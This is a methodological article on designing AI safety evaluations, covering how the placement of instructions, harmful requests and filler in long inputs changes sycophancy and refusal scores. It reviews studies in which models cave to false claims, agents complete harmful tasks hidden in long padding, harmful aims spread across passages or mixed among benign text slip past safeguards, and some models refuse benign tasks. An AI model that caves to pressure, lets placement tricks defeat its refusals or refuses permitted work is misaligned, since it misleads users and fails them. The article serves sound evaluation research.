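*Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, also found the reversed direction. The researchers ran 1.2 million trials with five open models and 500 medical questions, putting the same false claim either in the first message or in a challenge after the model had answered. Models gave in to 2.53% of the early claims and 6.99% of the late ones, and the late rate was higher in four of the five models. The two rates measure different events, because the researchers kept a late challenge only if the model's first answer was correct.

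Fabricated evidence had opposite effects at the two placements. Citing several fake sources in the first message raised the rate from 1.99% to 3.08%, but citing them in a later challenge lowered it from 8.69% to 5.67%. Averaged over both placements, the rate fell slightly, from 5.16% to 4.30%, so an evaluator who reported only the average would have missed the harm from early fake evidence.

SycEval's naming problem is simple to fix. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt the benchmark with a target in both templates at all four strengths. A timing comparison with these templates would still change the voice as well as the timing, because the late version is a personal disagreement and the early one is a neutral note.

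### Moving a format instruction

SycEval puts its format instruction in the user's objection. Gupta and colleagues tested the effect of giving the instruction with the question instead. In the multiple-choice test, the user argued for a wrong answer, and the instruction was to reply with a single letter.

Moving the instruction from the objection to the question raised the rate of caving (giving up a correct answer) by 19.0 percentage points on Qwen2.5-3B and lowered it by 7.8 points on Qwen3-4B. These figures cover the 36 questions that both models first answered correctly. If the two models responded alike to the move, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about six times in 1,000 (p = 0.0059).

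The instruction's position affects how the models compare. Across all the questions each model first answered correctly, Qwen2.5-3B caved in 33.2% of responses and Qwen3-4B in 7.8% when the instruction was in the objection. When the instruction was with the question, the rates were 47.5% and 0%. Qwen3-4B caved less often in both cases, but the gap was 25.4 percentage points in the first and 47.5 in the second.

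The evidence for each model on its own is weak. Qwen2.5-3B's change shrinks to +14.3 pp and is no longer significant when all 42 of its questions are included. For Qwen3-4B's change, the audit gives a p-value of 0.10 in one place and 0.017 in another. The difference between the models remains significant after correcting for the six main tests, but not after correcting for all 41 comparisons in the audit.

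The two instructions also had slightly different wording, and only the one with the question ended in the cue "Answer:". Gupta and colleagues consider wording an unlikely explanation because its effect should go in the same direction for both models. That isn't a strong argument, since two models can react differently to wording just as they can to position. Every arm ended with another request for a single letter, so the instruction that moved was never the last one before the graded answer.

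The free-form test is cleaner because the same text was moved. Llama's follow rate fell by 5.1 pp when SycEval's instruction to answer concisely came with the question instead of the objection. Qwen3-4B's rate rose by 0.7 pp, and an equivalence test confirmed that any effect was small. The pooled figure understates the change in Llama, which gave up 54.7% of its right answers when the instruction was in the objection and 42.8% when it was in the question.

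Even this result depends on the rest of the template. When the user also named a target, moving the instruction lowered Llama's follow rate by a similar amount (4.6 percentage points), but the share of correct answers that Llama abandoned rose slightly, from 79.5% to 81.8%. The effect of position may also come partly from reply length. Without a named target, Llama's replies grew from about 175 to 509 characters when the instruction moved to the question.

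All of these results come from one benchmark and three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Gupta and colleagues couldn't afford to test frontier models, so the effect sizes are a poor guide to what those models would do. The audit's three checks are still useful, because they apply to the template whatever the model:

- If one arm in a timing comparison names an answer, the others should too.
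- Each instruction should be in the same turn in every arm, unless its position is the variable under test.
- The results should show separately how often models gave up right answers and how often they accepted corrections.

### When agent software changes the context

Agent software is harder to check than a template because one test item can trigger several model calls, each with its own context. Gringras tested six leading models from early 2026 on four safety benchmarks, first directly and then inside three scaffolds (software that organises a model's calls and tools). The study included 60,112 scored responses.

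One scaffold, map-reduce, splits a task into sub-questions, sends each to a separate "worker" call and combines the answers in a final call. It lowered the average safety score from 75.9% to 68.6%, while the other two scaffolds lowered it by less than one percentage point.

Gringras recorded the inputs at each stage of 150 map-reduce runs. Answer options appeared in 75 of the 150 inputs to the splitting call and the same number of inputs to the final call, but in only 8 of the 423 worker inputs. Some items never had options, but for most of those that did, the workers were answering an open-ended question. An evaluator who checked only the original prompt and the final answer would not have noticed that the workers' options were missing.

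Gringras then built the equivalent of the missing arm, a version that gave every worker the options and a note to consider them. On 200 questions, this version recovered 91% of the loss for Claude Opus 4.6, 66% for DeepSeek V3.2, 63% for Mistral Large 2, 40% for GPT-5.2 and none for Llama 4. Because the note also changed the workers' prompts, the recovery may not be due to the options alone.

The scaffolds also changed the system prompt. In the splitting call, and in calls where a second copy of the model criticised an answer, the scaffold's instructions replaced the benchmark's. A keyword search still found matches in every recorded call except the splitting ones, presumably because it also counted generic words such as "helpful". Evaluators should search for the full text of an instruction. Gringras recommends that audits measure the share of safety-critical instructions that reach the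 worker calls.

None of this is evidence of a position effect, because the workers' options disappeared rather than moved, and Gringras never varied position on its own. The study's other main finding concerns response format. Models scored 19.6 pp higher on sycophancy and 4.8 pp higher on BBQ with open-ended questions than with multiple choice, but 9.2 pp lower on MMLU. A script graded the multiple-choice answers and a judge graded the open-ended ones, so these gaps reflect the grading method as well as the format, and citing them as the size of a placement effect would be a mistake.

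In long agent runs, software may also replace the conversation so far with a summary, a process called compaction. A rule from the user's first message may then move into the summary or be lost. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) reports that, in one set of coding sessions, summaries kept at most 28.6% of users' standing constraints. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what not to do six times more often than descriptions of what to build.

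A log of the whole conversation would still show the rule near the top, even if the rule was missing from the model's input. Evaluators should therefore save the input to the call in which the model misbehaved or resisted the temptation, and check whether it contains the rule.

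## Choosing placements and an experimental design

Evaluators need to decide which of the listed placements to test based on what they want the score to describe. It could describe the model's behaviour at the placements expected in use, its average behaviour over all placements, or its behaviour at the worst one. They need to choose before designing the experiment, because they can't work out the worst case from tests of only the usual placement.

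### Typical, average or worst placement

When the evaluator knows the product, the test should use the typical placement and copy the product's layout, including any conversation before the user's last message. In *Beyond the Final Prompt* (2026), an AI judge compared answers to the last message of a conversation given with and without the earlier turns, and about 45% of the answers differed materially. If the product cuts or summarises old turns, the test should too.

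An average over placements suits a developer who doesn't yet know how customers will use the model. *State of What Art?* (2024) similarly recommends averaging performance over differently worded instructions for developers presenting a new model. For someone building a single application, it recommends the best performance, because they can find the best wording and keep it. A company can likewise try its own safety rule at several places in the system prompt and keep the best one. Users decide where harmful requests go, so the company can't choose the best placement for those.

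The worst placement matters when somebody who wants the model to fail can choose the placement. Evaluators will probably have to search for it separately for each model. *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that models in the Llama family shared a worst paraphrase only 2% of the time, and models in the Gemma family 13%. Placement may be easier to predict than wording, but moving harmful content to the middle has made some models safer and others less safe.

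Picking the lowest score also exaggerates the problem. Suppose a model refuses 85% of harmful requests at all four placements, and the evaluator tests each placement with a different set of 50 requests. The lowest of the four scores will be about 80% on average, by chance alone. The evaluator should therefore rerun the worst placement with new requests and report the new score. *State of What Art?* gives the same advice for the best wording.

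"Worst" can also apply to each request separately. LongSafety counts a case as safe only if the model responds safely at every placement. Adding placements can lower this score but cannot raise it, so two such scores are comparable only if they cover the same placements. For example, a model that refuses 95% of requests at each of ten placements would refuse about 60% at all ten if its failures were independent across placements.

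### Four designs

Suppose an evaluator has 200 harmful requests and wants to know about four placements in a long document.

| Design | Runs | What the evaluator learns | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed placement | 200 | The refusal rate at that placement | The rate anywhere else |
| Random placement, recorded for each request | 200 | The average, and a rough rate per placement from about 50 requests each | Whether moving a given request changes the result |
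| Full counterbalancing, with every request at every placement | 800 | The average, a better rate per placement, and which requests are sensitive | Other placements and lengths |
| Sweep of nine placements at three lengths | 5,400 | A curve for each length | Lengths and fillers outside the grid |

A fixed placement is enough if the product has only one. To estimate an average across placements, the evaluator can assign them at random. This is no more expensive than using a fixed placement, but one placement may get harder requests than another by chance. The evaluator can reduce this risk by dividing the requests into four groups of similar difficulty, one for each placement. The groups can swap placements in any later rounds.

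Psychologists who study language often rotate groups like this. *Analysing data from the psycholinguistic visual-world paradigm* describes two lists of test items. The odd-numbered items appear under one condition in the first list and under the other in the second. Each participant sees only one list, because people who meet an item twice may notice the pattern. A model that starts each run with a fresh context carries nothing over from the previous run, so evaluators can put every request at every placement, which makes full counterbalancing much easier than it is with people.

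The number of runs in a sweep grows quickly. Context Rot Evaluation used only two main placements, but its combinations of filler and length still required 900 runs for each of the older models. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* sensibly recommends reporting accuracy at each position and including at least one position away from the ends.

*Mixing Matters* (2026) also recommends full position curves, after finding that the prompt's layout could change a curve as much as the choice of model family. A sweep over lengths should also record each length as a share of the context window. As Veseli and colleagues point out, 3,000 tokens fill 38% of an 8,000-token window but only about 2% of a 128,000-token one.

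To get a worst-case score on a limited budget, I would first run a coarse sweep with a few dozen requests to find the weak placements, then fully counterbalance those placements with new requests.

### Latin squares

Counterbalancing is harder when several elements change places at once. Four documents can appear in 24 orders, and ten can appear in more than 3.6 million. A Latin square is a small set of orders in which each element occupies each position exactly once. Here are two 4 by 4 squares for documents A, B, C and D, with one order per row:

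| Order | Simple rotation | Williams square |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A B C D | A B D C |
| 2 | B C D A | B C A D |
| 3 | C D A B | C D B A |
| 4 | D A B C | D A C B |

Both squares balance position, but in the simple rotation, A comes immediately before B in three of the four orders and never immediately before C or D. If A changes how the model reads the next document, nearly all of that effect falls on B. In the Williams square, every document comes immediately before every other document exactly once.

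The second square is named after Williams (1949). *Experimental Designs Balanced for the Estimation of Residual Effects of Treatments* describes designs for applying several treatments in succession to the same experimental material. An earlier treatment might still have an effect when the next one began, so the design had to balance what came before each treatment.

Yuan and Yuan (2026), in *Rotation Is Not Enough*, compared simple rotation with a Williams square for language models answering six-option questions. They averaged each model's answers over six orders and estimated how much of the variation due to order remained. For Qwen3.8-27B, 13.5% remained after simple rotation and 5.2% after a Williams square. The Williams square also left less of this variation for the other six models.

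Rotating the options never reverses their circular order. Suppose A gains from coming before B, B from coming before C, and C from coming before A. The rotations ABC, BCA and CAB all preserve this cycle, so averaging over them can't remove its effect. A Williams square includes the reverse of each order, which cancels the effect.

The gain in accuracy was small, at 0.69 percentage points across all seven models, and it missed the threshold Yuan and Yuan had set in advance. But a Williams square needs no more runs than rotation when the number of elements is even, so there is little reason not to use it. When the number is odd, a design that balances positions and includes the reverse of each order needs at least twice as many orders as elements.

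*Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (2026) is a good practical example. It asked 16 models to choose among ten therapeutic frameworks for 15 written cases. For each case, it listed the frameworks in ten orders from a Williams square and repeated each order three times, giving 450 runs per model. Every model received the same orders, and the researchers recorded the random seed so that others could reproduce them.

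### Carry-over between items

Carry-over is the effect of one test item on the response to a later one. Survey researchers have long had to deal with it, because the same person answers the whole questionnaire. According to Pew Research Center's *question order*, a question's placement can affect the result more than its wording does.

*Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, 2026) describes a Gallup poll from September 1997 in which half the respondents rated Bill Clinton's honesty before Al Gore's, and the other half rated Gore first. Among those asked about Clinton first, 50% called him honest and trustworthy, compared with 57% of those asked about him second. For Gore, the figures were 68% when he came first and 60% when he came second. Gore's lead was therefore 18 points when each man came first, but only 3 points when each came second.

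Models show carry-over too. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 models questionnaires about their intentions and then tested their behaviour. Stated intentions about sycophancy correlated with later behaviour at +0.47 when both parts were in the same conversation, but at −0.07 when the behavioural test started in a new one. An evaluator who used only the shared conversation could have concluded that the questionnaire predicts sycophancy, when it had probably influenced the behaviour.

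The same change barely affected the test of implicit bias, so carry-over depends on the behaviour being tested. Kocielnik and colleagues recommend separate sessions for safety tests meant to predict behaviour in deployment.

A fresh context removes carry-over from earlier items and answers because they are no longer in the input, but only if nothing else persists. A chatbot's memory feature may bring back earlier conversations, and an agent may find files it left behind in the previous run, so the evaluator needs to reset those too.

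*QSTN* (2025), a software framework for giving questionnaires to models, can present questions one after another in the same conversation, all in one message, or each in a new context. A new context for each question is the best default for safety items. The other two options save computation, but putting many items in one prompt can lower performance for reasons other than length. In *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026), more than doubling the length of each item made little difference to performance when the number of items stayed the same.

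If items must share a context, counterbalancing helps only when the carry-over is symmetric, as *The Problem of Carryover Effects (2 of 2)* explains. Suppose seeing item X first raises refusals on item Y by 10 percentage points, and vice versa. Running each order half the time adds 5 points to both averages and leaves the difference between them unchanged. If X affects Y but Y doesn't affect X, the difference will be wrong by 5 points even though the orders are balanced.

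### Separating placement from length

Filler before a task makes the context longer without moving the task away from the answer. Filler after the task does both. These four arms separate the effects, with lengths in tokens:

| Arm | Filler before task | Filler after task | Total filler | Distance from task to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Filler first | 8,000 | 0 | 8,000 | 0 |
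| Filler on both sides | 4,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 4,000 |
| Filler last | 0 | 8,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 |

The last three arms isolate placement because they have the same length and filler. Comparing the first two shows what extra length does when the task stays next to the answer. Comparing the task alone with "filler last" confounds the effect of length with the effect of distance between the task and the answer.

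Even the comparison of the first two arms doesn't isolate length, because the task is no longer at the start of the context. Added filler must go before or after the task, so it moves the task further from the start, from the answer, or from both. The evaluator has to choose which distance to hold fixed, and distance from the answer is usually the better choice. However, a model with a strong primacy effect could still behave differently because the task has moved away from the start.

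*When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) tested harmful agent tasks with padding placed either before or after the task. For the two models compared, performance deteriorated more slowly when the padding came before the task. The main refusal results use padding after the task, so the changes in refusal can't be attributed to length alone.

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) controlled more carefully for the distance between the evidence and the question. They put up to 30,000 tokens of blank space before the evidence and kept the evidence next to the question. Accuracy still fell by up to 20 percentage points for a small Llama model and 17 for a small Mistral model, and they concluded that context length itself harms performance.

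*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) gives a reason to doubt part of that conclusion. Blank space isn't a neutral filler, at least for Qwen2.5-1.5B, which scored 59.1% on a general knowledge test without filler, 57.5% with about 4,000 tokens of neutral text and 36.0% with the same amount of blank space.

Hiding the filler from the model's attention doesn't solve the problem. In a task that required finding a number in a 32,000-token input, hiding the filler lowered the same model's score by 46 percentage points, while leaving it visible didn't lower the score at all. Liu suggests that hidden filler creates long gaps unlike any in the model's training, and recommends that any claim about length include a control with visible neutral text. This evidence comes mostly from very small models and simple retrieval, and length may well lower scores more in reasoning tasks.

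The filler's content also affects accuracy. In inputs of up to about 2,000 tokens, the five models Liu tested were 97% to 100% accurate when no filler statement gave a different value for the fact in question, but only 25% to 52% accurate when at least one did. Statements in the same format about other things had much less effect.

For a safety test, this suggests three checks on the filler:

- Use the same passages in every placement arm, so that only their side of the task changes.
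- Search them for anything that answers, contradicts or repeats the task. Veseli and colleagues left out one type of padding because it repeated the relevant text at several positions.
- Run at least one arm with neutral prose and one with text that resembles the task.

A different control is necessary when only one arm contains an extra element, such as a warning. The added text lengthens the context and moves whatever comes before it further from the answer. The comparison arm should have neutral text of the same length in the same position, so that only the content differs.

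*The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) shows how useful it can be to test several placements. The researchers inserted a wrong answer at the start, middle or end of 500 worked maths solutions, and only placing it at the end made the model more likely to adopt it. In a sample of 100, the model followed the wrong answer at the end 32% of the time, compared with 0% when a neutral sentence replaced it.

The paper attributes the effect to the content of the text and rules out position, which goes too far because the same wrong answer had no such effect at the start. An evaluator needs both controls: the neutral sentence shows that being last isn't enough to produce the effect, and moving the wrong answer shows that position still matters. The duplicate-at-end probe can't replace either control, because adding a copy changes repetition and position together.

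### How many items to test

Suppose a model refuses about 85% of requests at each of two placements, and the evaluator uses a different set of 50 requests at each. The 95% margin of error on the difference is

1.96 × √(2 × 0.85 × 0.15 / 50) ≈ 0.14,

or 14 percentage points. A measured difference of 10 points could easily be due to chance.

The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of requests, so reducing it from 14 to 5 points takes about 7.8 times as many, or 392 per arm and 784 in total. This still isn't enough to detect a 5-point effect reliably, because if the true difference is 5 points, the measured one will fall below 5 about half the time. Detecting it in 80% of experiments takes about 800 requests per arm. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a sample-size formula that accounts for this probability, known as statistical power.

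Running the same requests in both arms usually needs fewer. Some requests are easy to refuse wherever they are and others are hard, and a paired comparison removes this variation. What matters is the share of requests, *d*, whose outcome changes between placements. If changes in the two directions are about equally common, the margin with *n* requests is roughly 1.96 × √(*d*/*n*). For a margin of 5 points:

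| Requests whose outcome changes | Requests needed | Runs in both arms |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77 | 154 |
| 10% | 154 | 308 |
| 20% | 308 | 616 |
| 25.5% | 392 | 784 |

The last row shows what we would expect if a request's results at the two placements were independent. Pairing then saves no runs, though it still halves the number of requests the evaluator has to write. If more than 25.5% of outcomes change, pairing needs more runs than separate sets, but this is unlikely when the same requests tend to be difficult at both placements.

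The savings matter in long-context tests. At 64,000 tokens per run, 308 runs use about 20 million input tokens and 784 runs use about 50 million.

Evaluators shouldn't count the versions of one request as separate requests. Fifty requests at four placements give 200 results, and treating them as independent would give a margin of error of about 5 points on an overall refusal rate of 85%. If each request had the same result at all four placements, the true margin would be about 10 points. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles the same problem in paraphrases by resampling whole questions, which keeps all versions of a question together.

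Repeating a run helps only if the model's answers vary. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that this variation was typically larger than the variation between questions. In its example of a 164-question test, averaging repeated answers reduced the standard error of a paired comparison from about 4 percentage points to between 1 and 2. But when Kang asked a small open model for direct judgements on 18 pairs of questions, the model's answers barely varied for 17 of them. Repeating those questions would have added very little, so learning more would have required writing new ones.

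Before the full test, the evaluator can pilot about 50 requests, running each one twice at each of two placements. This gives a rough estimate of *d* and shows how often the model changes its answer when the placement stays the same.

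## Placing a harmful request in a long input

Several studies have found that models respond less safely when a harmful request comes in a long input. They give much less evidence about the effect of the request's position, because most of them changed length and position together or reported one score for several positions. The studies also differ in what they count as safe, and in some tests a model that loses track of the request scores the same as one that refuses it.

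### LongSafety and its two chances to fail

LongSafety tests each instruction twice, once before its document and once after, and counts a case as safe only if both answers are safe. Lu and colleagues tested 16 models this way, most of them from 2024, and all except the Claude 3.5 models had safety rates below 55%.

The length is the same at both placements, but the combined rate can't show a position effect. Each of these hypothetical patterns would produce GPT-4o's combined rate of 40.4%, against 73.7% for the instruction alone:

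| Possible pattern | Safe, instruction first | Safe, instruction last | Position effect | Average loss from adding the document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers always fall on the same cases | 40.4% | 40.4% | 0 pp | 33.3 pp |
| Unsafe answers fall independently | 63.6% | 63.6% | 0 pp | 10.1 pp |
| Unsafe answers never fall on the same case | 70.2% | 70.2% | 0 pp | 3.5 pp |
| Every unsafe answer comes with the instruction last | 100% | 40.4% | 59.6 pp | 3.5 pp |

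The third pattern is unlikely, because models should tend to give unsafe answers to requests that are hard to refuse wherever they are placed. If the two placements were equally safe, the document probably lowered GPT-4o's rate by more than 10 percentage points. The same reasoning implies a drop of more than 37 points for Llama-3.1-8B, whose combined rate was 13.4%. The drop could be smaller if one placement was much safer than the other, but that would be a large position effect. Distinguishing these cases requires separate rates for the two placements.

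An evaluator can easily fix the short-input baseline by running the bare instruction twice and counting it as safe only if both answers are safe, which gives the model the same two chances to fail. GPT-4o's baseline would then be between 47.4% and 73.7%, depending on how often its unsafe answers repeat. The combined rate of 40.4% is below that range, so adding the document did reduce safety, but the drop could be as small as 7 points instead of 33.

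Judging two answers per case also creates two opportunities for error. LongSafety's judge, which combines several language-model roles, was 92% accurate on the benchmark's test set. Suppose it wrongly labelled 8% of safe answers as unsafe. A model that always answered safely would score 92% if each case had one answer, but only about 85% if both answers had to pass.

### Agent tasks with up to 200,000 tokens of padding

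Hadeliya and colleagues tested much longer inputs with AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks that require an agent to use several simulated tools, such as a search engine or a social media account. Its public test set has 44 tasks in eight categories, including fraud and disinformation. The researchers used the easiest version of each task, which includes step-by-step instructions and a hint about which tool to call first. They chose it so that task difficulty would be unlikely to explain a low score in a long context.

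Besides the refusal rate, they measured a harm score, which is the share of a task's requirements that the agent met. They also scored the agents on benign tasks. These are the main results with random tokens placed after the task:

| Model | Refusal of harmful tasks | Score on benign tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | Rose from about 5% to about 40% at 200,000 tokens | Fell from 80% to 40% |
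| Grok 4 Fast | Fell from about 80% to 10% or 40% at 200,000 tokens | Fell to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Fell slightly, then jumped near the model's input limit | Fell by about 10 pp |
| GPT-5 | Stayed very high | Stable up to 10,000 tokens, the longest padding tested |

Grok's entry has two figures because the paper is inconsistent. The abstract gives a fall from about 80% to about 10%, but the results section describes the rate at 200,000 tokens as half its original level, which would be about 40%. The rate falls in both accounts, but the size of the fall is uncertain by about 30 percentage points.

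Given the benign scores, the refusal rates don't show that long inputs made GPT-4.1-nano safer or Grok more dangerous. At 200,000 tokens, Grok completed none of the benign tasks, so it was unlikely to be able to complete the harmful tasks it didn't refuse. A low harm score at that length reflects incapacity and is almost no evidence about Grok's willingness to cause harm. Grok's refusals may have fallen for the same reason, since a model that has lost track of a task can't recognise it as harmful.

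GPT-4.1-nano's harm score fell to about a third of its original level. Its score on benign tasks halved, and the share of harmful tasks it didn't refuse fell from about 95% to 60%. If the model lost as much ability on harmful tasks as on benign ones, we would expect its harm score to fall to 0.5 × 60/95, or about 32% of its original level. The two changes are therefore enough to explain the fall, with lost ability contributing somewhat more than refusals. This is only an approximation, partly because some of the drop on benign tasks could come from refusals.

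The increase in refusals with padding may not reflect better judgement. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals. They also note that models with aggressive safety mechanisms, such as Grok, may refuse benign tasks. If padding raises refusals equally for harmful and benign tasks, the model has not become better at telling them apart.

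An agent may call a few tools and gather information before refusing. The judge records a refusal, but the scoring rules can still give partial credit for the completed steps, so the same run can count as both a refusal and partly harmful. These delayed refusals were a small share of the total, though they became relatively more common in long contexts, especially for Grok.

The harm scores of GPT-4.1-nano and Grok declined more slowly when the padding came before the task. The agents therefore carried out more of the harmful work when the task was close to the point where they began acting. The researchers attribute this to the shorter distance between the task and the response. They could be right, but fewer refusals at that placement would also raise the harm scores. Benign scores and refusal rates for both placements would distinguish between the two explanations.

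The content of the padding also mattered, at least for GPT-4.1-nano. Its harm scores were highest with fiction, followed by related encyclopedia and textbook passages, then random tokens, and were lowest with descriptions of other tasks. This resembles the maths results from Context Rot Evaluation, where filler that looked like the task reduced performance most. The effect of content also limits what we can infer about ordinary use from the main refusal results, because few users paste 200,000 random tokens after a request.

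### When the model must infer the harmful aim

A harmful aim may be spread across several parts of an input. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 100 harmful aims, each presented in two forms. One form stated the aim in full in a single passage, and the other implied it through several incomplete passages. They placed the passages at random positions in books of up to 64,000 tokens and always ended with the same neutral question.

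A judge scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the safety ratio is the share of answers that scored below 5. This is not a refusal rate, because an answer that includes prohibited content but doesn't fully carry out the request's aim can score 4 and count as safe, and so can a confused answer.

This table gives the overall average and the results for five of the models. The figures for inferred aims are averages over three ways of dividing the information.

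| Safety ratio | Stated, no filler | Stated, 64,000 tokens | Inferred, no filler | Inferred, 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 models | 100% | 95% | 56% | 42% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 85% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 81% | 52% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 100% | 98% | 91% | 40% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking | 100% | 100% | 44% | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 55% | 27% | 6% |

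Most of the difference between stated and inferred aims exists without any filler. The average gap was 44.4 percentage points with no filler, rose to 52.6 points at 16,000 tokens, and was the same at 64,000. The 95% intervals for no filler (40.4 to 48.4) and 16,000 tokens (49.2 to 56.0) don't overlap, so the increase probably isn't due to the choice of requests.

Individual models also differed widely from the averages. When the aim had to be inferred, Qwen was safer in the longest context than with no filler. Gemini 3 Flash became much less safe even when the aim was stated in full, so a test using only explicit requests would have detected its problem but missed Claude Sonnet 4.5's.

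To check whether the models could combine the passages, the researchers built benign versions with the same structure. When they had to infer the benign aim, GPT-oss-20b, GPT-oss-120b and Gemini 3 Flash were 95% to 100% accurate at every length. An inability to combine the passages therefore can't explain the low safety ratios of GPT-oss-120b and Gemini 3 Flash at 64,000 tokens, and if anything would have raised them.

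Inability is a more serious concern when the aim is stated. At 64,000 tokens, 99% of GPT-oss-20b's answers to harmful stated requests counted as safe, but it handled only 75% of the benign ones correctly, so some of the safe answers may have been failures to do the task. Dividing the 1% unsafe rate by the 75% benign accuracy gives a corrected unsafe rate of about 1.3%. For the hardest kind of inferred aim, benign accuracy was 100%, so the unsafe rate stays at 60%. The correction barely changes the gap between the two rates, but the benign results were needed to establish this.

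### What the fragment-position test rules out

Fu and colleagues also moved the passages between the start, early middle, late middle and end of the context. GPT-oss-120b's safety ratio hardly changed. For this model, that rules out the simple explanation that long contexts are less safe because the model makes less use of the passages that fall in the middle.

The other 14 models didn't take this test, so the result doesn't cover them. It is also weak evidence about requests stated in full, because the test moved only the pieces of inferred aims. Gemini 3 Flash's 45-point loss on stated aims could still depend heavily on position.

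The distance between the pieces turned out to matter for GPT-oss-120b. In a further test at up to 16,000 tokens, the researchers compared pieces placed side by side with pieces spread through the whole context. Combining those results with the main ones shows how much of the decline came with the added text and how much came with the spreading:

| Safety ratio, inferred aims | GPT-oss-120b | GPT-oss-20b |
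|---|---|---|
| No filler | 91.3% | 89.0% |
| 16,000 tokens, pieces side by side | 79.0% | 70.0% |
| 16,000 tokens, pieces spread out | 58.3% | 66.7% |

For GPT-oss-120b, adding text lowered the ratio by about 12 percentage points, and spreading the pieces out lowered it by another 21. For GPT-oss-20b, the drops were 19 and 3 points, and the 3-point drop could easily be chance. Comparing only the first and last rows would attribute both models' entire decline to length, even though most of the larger model's decline came from spreading the pieces out. An evaluator who spreads related material through a document should therefore record the distance between the pieces as well as their positions.

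Long inputs also reduced GPT-oss-120b's safety less when it used more reasoning. At low effort, its safety ratio on inferred aims fell from 72% with no filler to 12% at 64,000 tokens, while at high effort it fell from 92% to 63%. Any report of results on long inputs should therefore include the reasoning setting.

### Harmful passages inside harmless tasks

Someone may also ask a model to do something ordinary, such as translating a document, when part of the document is harmful. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* tests the effect of position in this setting most directly. The researchers combined one hateful passage with four harmless ones, each about 100 tokens long, and moved the hateful passage through all five positions. They used 94 hateful passages and six older models.

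In the translation task, Llama 3 produced harmful output most often (80%) when the passage was third, and Llama 2 did so most often (51%) when it was fourth. Gemma and GPT-4 Turbo also had their highest rates with the passage somewhere in the middle and their lowest with it last.

Vicuna and GPT-3.5 Turbo did the opposite, producing less harmful output when the harmful passage was in the middle than when it came first. When the researchers read the responses, they found that the models had left out the middle passage. The models would presumably have left out a harmless passage in the same position too, so the reduction is probably not a sign of better safety.

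The researchers suggest that text in the middle is more likely to get past the model's safeguards, but also more likely to be overlooked when the model does the task. The first effect is larger in a model with strong safeguards because there are more refusals to prevent, so its harmful output rises. In a model that rarely refuses, the main effect is that it skips the passage. This explanation fits the six models, but the study didn't measure the two effects separately. A follow-up study could do so by putting a distinctive harmless passage in each position and checking whether it appears in the translation.

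Another test in the same study varied position along with the amount of harmful text. The researchers filled between 10% and 100% of a text with copies of a harmful passage, always starting from the beginning. Harmful output fell as the share rose, by 29 to 49 percentage points for four of the models, and the researchers concluded that mixing in harmless text helps harmful text get past the safeguards. But at 100%, the harmful copies also reach the end of the text, where Gemma and GPT-4 Turbo responded most safely, so some of the difference may come from position. Testing a fixed number of copies at different positions would show how much.

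These results show what can happen but are poor evidence about current models. The inputs were only about 500 tokens long, all the passages came from one category of harm, and the effect was weaker when the task was to write new posts on the passage's topic. The study didn't run the position test on its newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. There is no reason to assume these models would be safer, since in the main experiment GPT-5.2 produced harmful output in 35.5% of cases, compared with 21.7% for GPT-4 Turbo.

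The findings also don't contradict GPT-oss-120b's result, which was flat across positions. That model had to combine incomplete pieces in a much longer text, while these models were given one complete passage in a short text. Evaluators probably have to measure a model's sensitivity to position separately for each kind of input.

### A procedure for testing placement

The following procedure avoids the main problems in these studies:

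1. Choose a total length and put the request in at least two positions, such as before and after the same filler. Add a middle position if the budget allows.
2. Write a benign twin for each harmful task. This is a harmless task that requires the same tools, the same number of steps and a similar amount of reading.
3. Run the harmful task and its twin at every position and length.
4. Put each run into one category: refusal, failure or completion. Record separately any refusal that comes after the agent has already acted, and any harmful task that it completes only in part.
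5. Report the counts for each position before combining them.

The harmless twin has to be as difficult as the harmful task. If the harmful task takes six tool calls and the twin takes two, the model may still complete the twin at an input length where it could no longer have completed the harmful task.

The categories need clear definitions, because models don't always refuse obviously. GPT-5 often responded to harmful tasks by offering a harmless alternative. The small model that Hadeliya and colleagues used as a judge missed these refusals, so they had to use a stronger judge and a revised prompt for GPT-5. A person should check a sample of the labels from every position, since a judge may also miss harmful text depending on its position. The researchers who moved hateful passages around labelled all the responses by hand for a similar reason.

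Here is an invented example with 100 harmful tasks and 100 twins at the same total length:

| Outcome (invented) | Request at the start | Request at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful task: refused | 30 | 60 |
| Harmful task: failed | 50 | 10 |
| Harmful task: completed | 20 | 30 |
| Benign twin: refused | 5 | 5 |
| Benign twin: failed | 60 | 10 |
| Benign twin: completed | 35 | 85 |

Relative to what it could do, the model was more willing to cause harm when the request was at the start of the input than at the end. It completed fewer harmful tasks with the request at the start (20, compared with 30 at the end), but it also refused only half as many. It completed fewer because it could rarely finish any task with the request there. It completed only 35 of the twins at the start, compared with 85 at the end. Dividing harmful completions by completed twins gives 57% at the start and 35% at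 the end.

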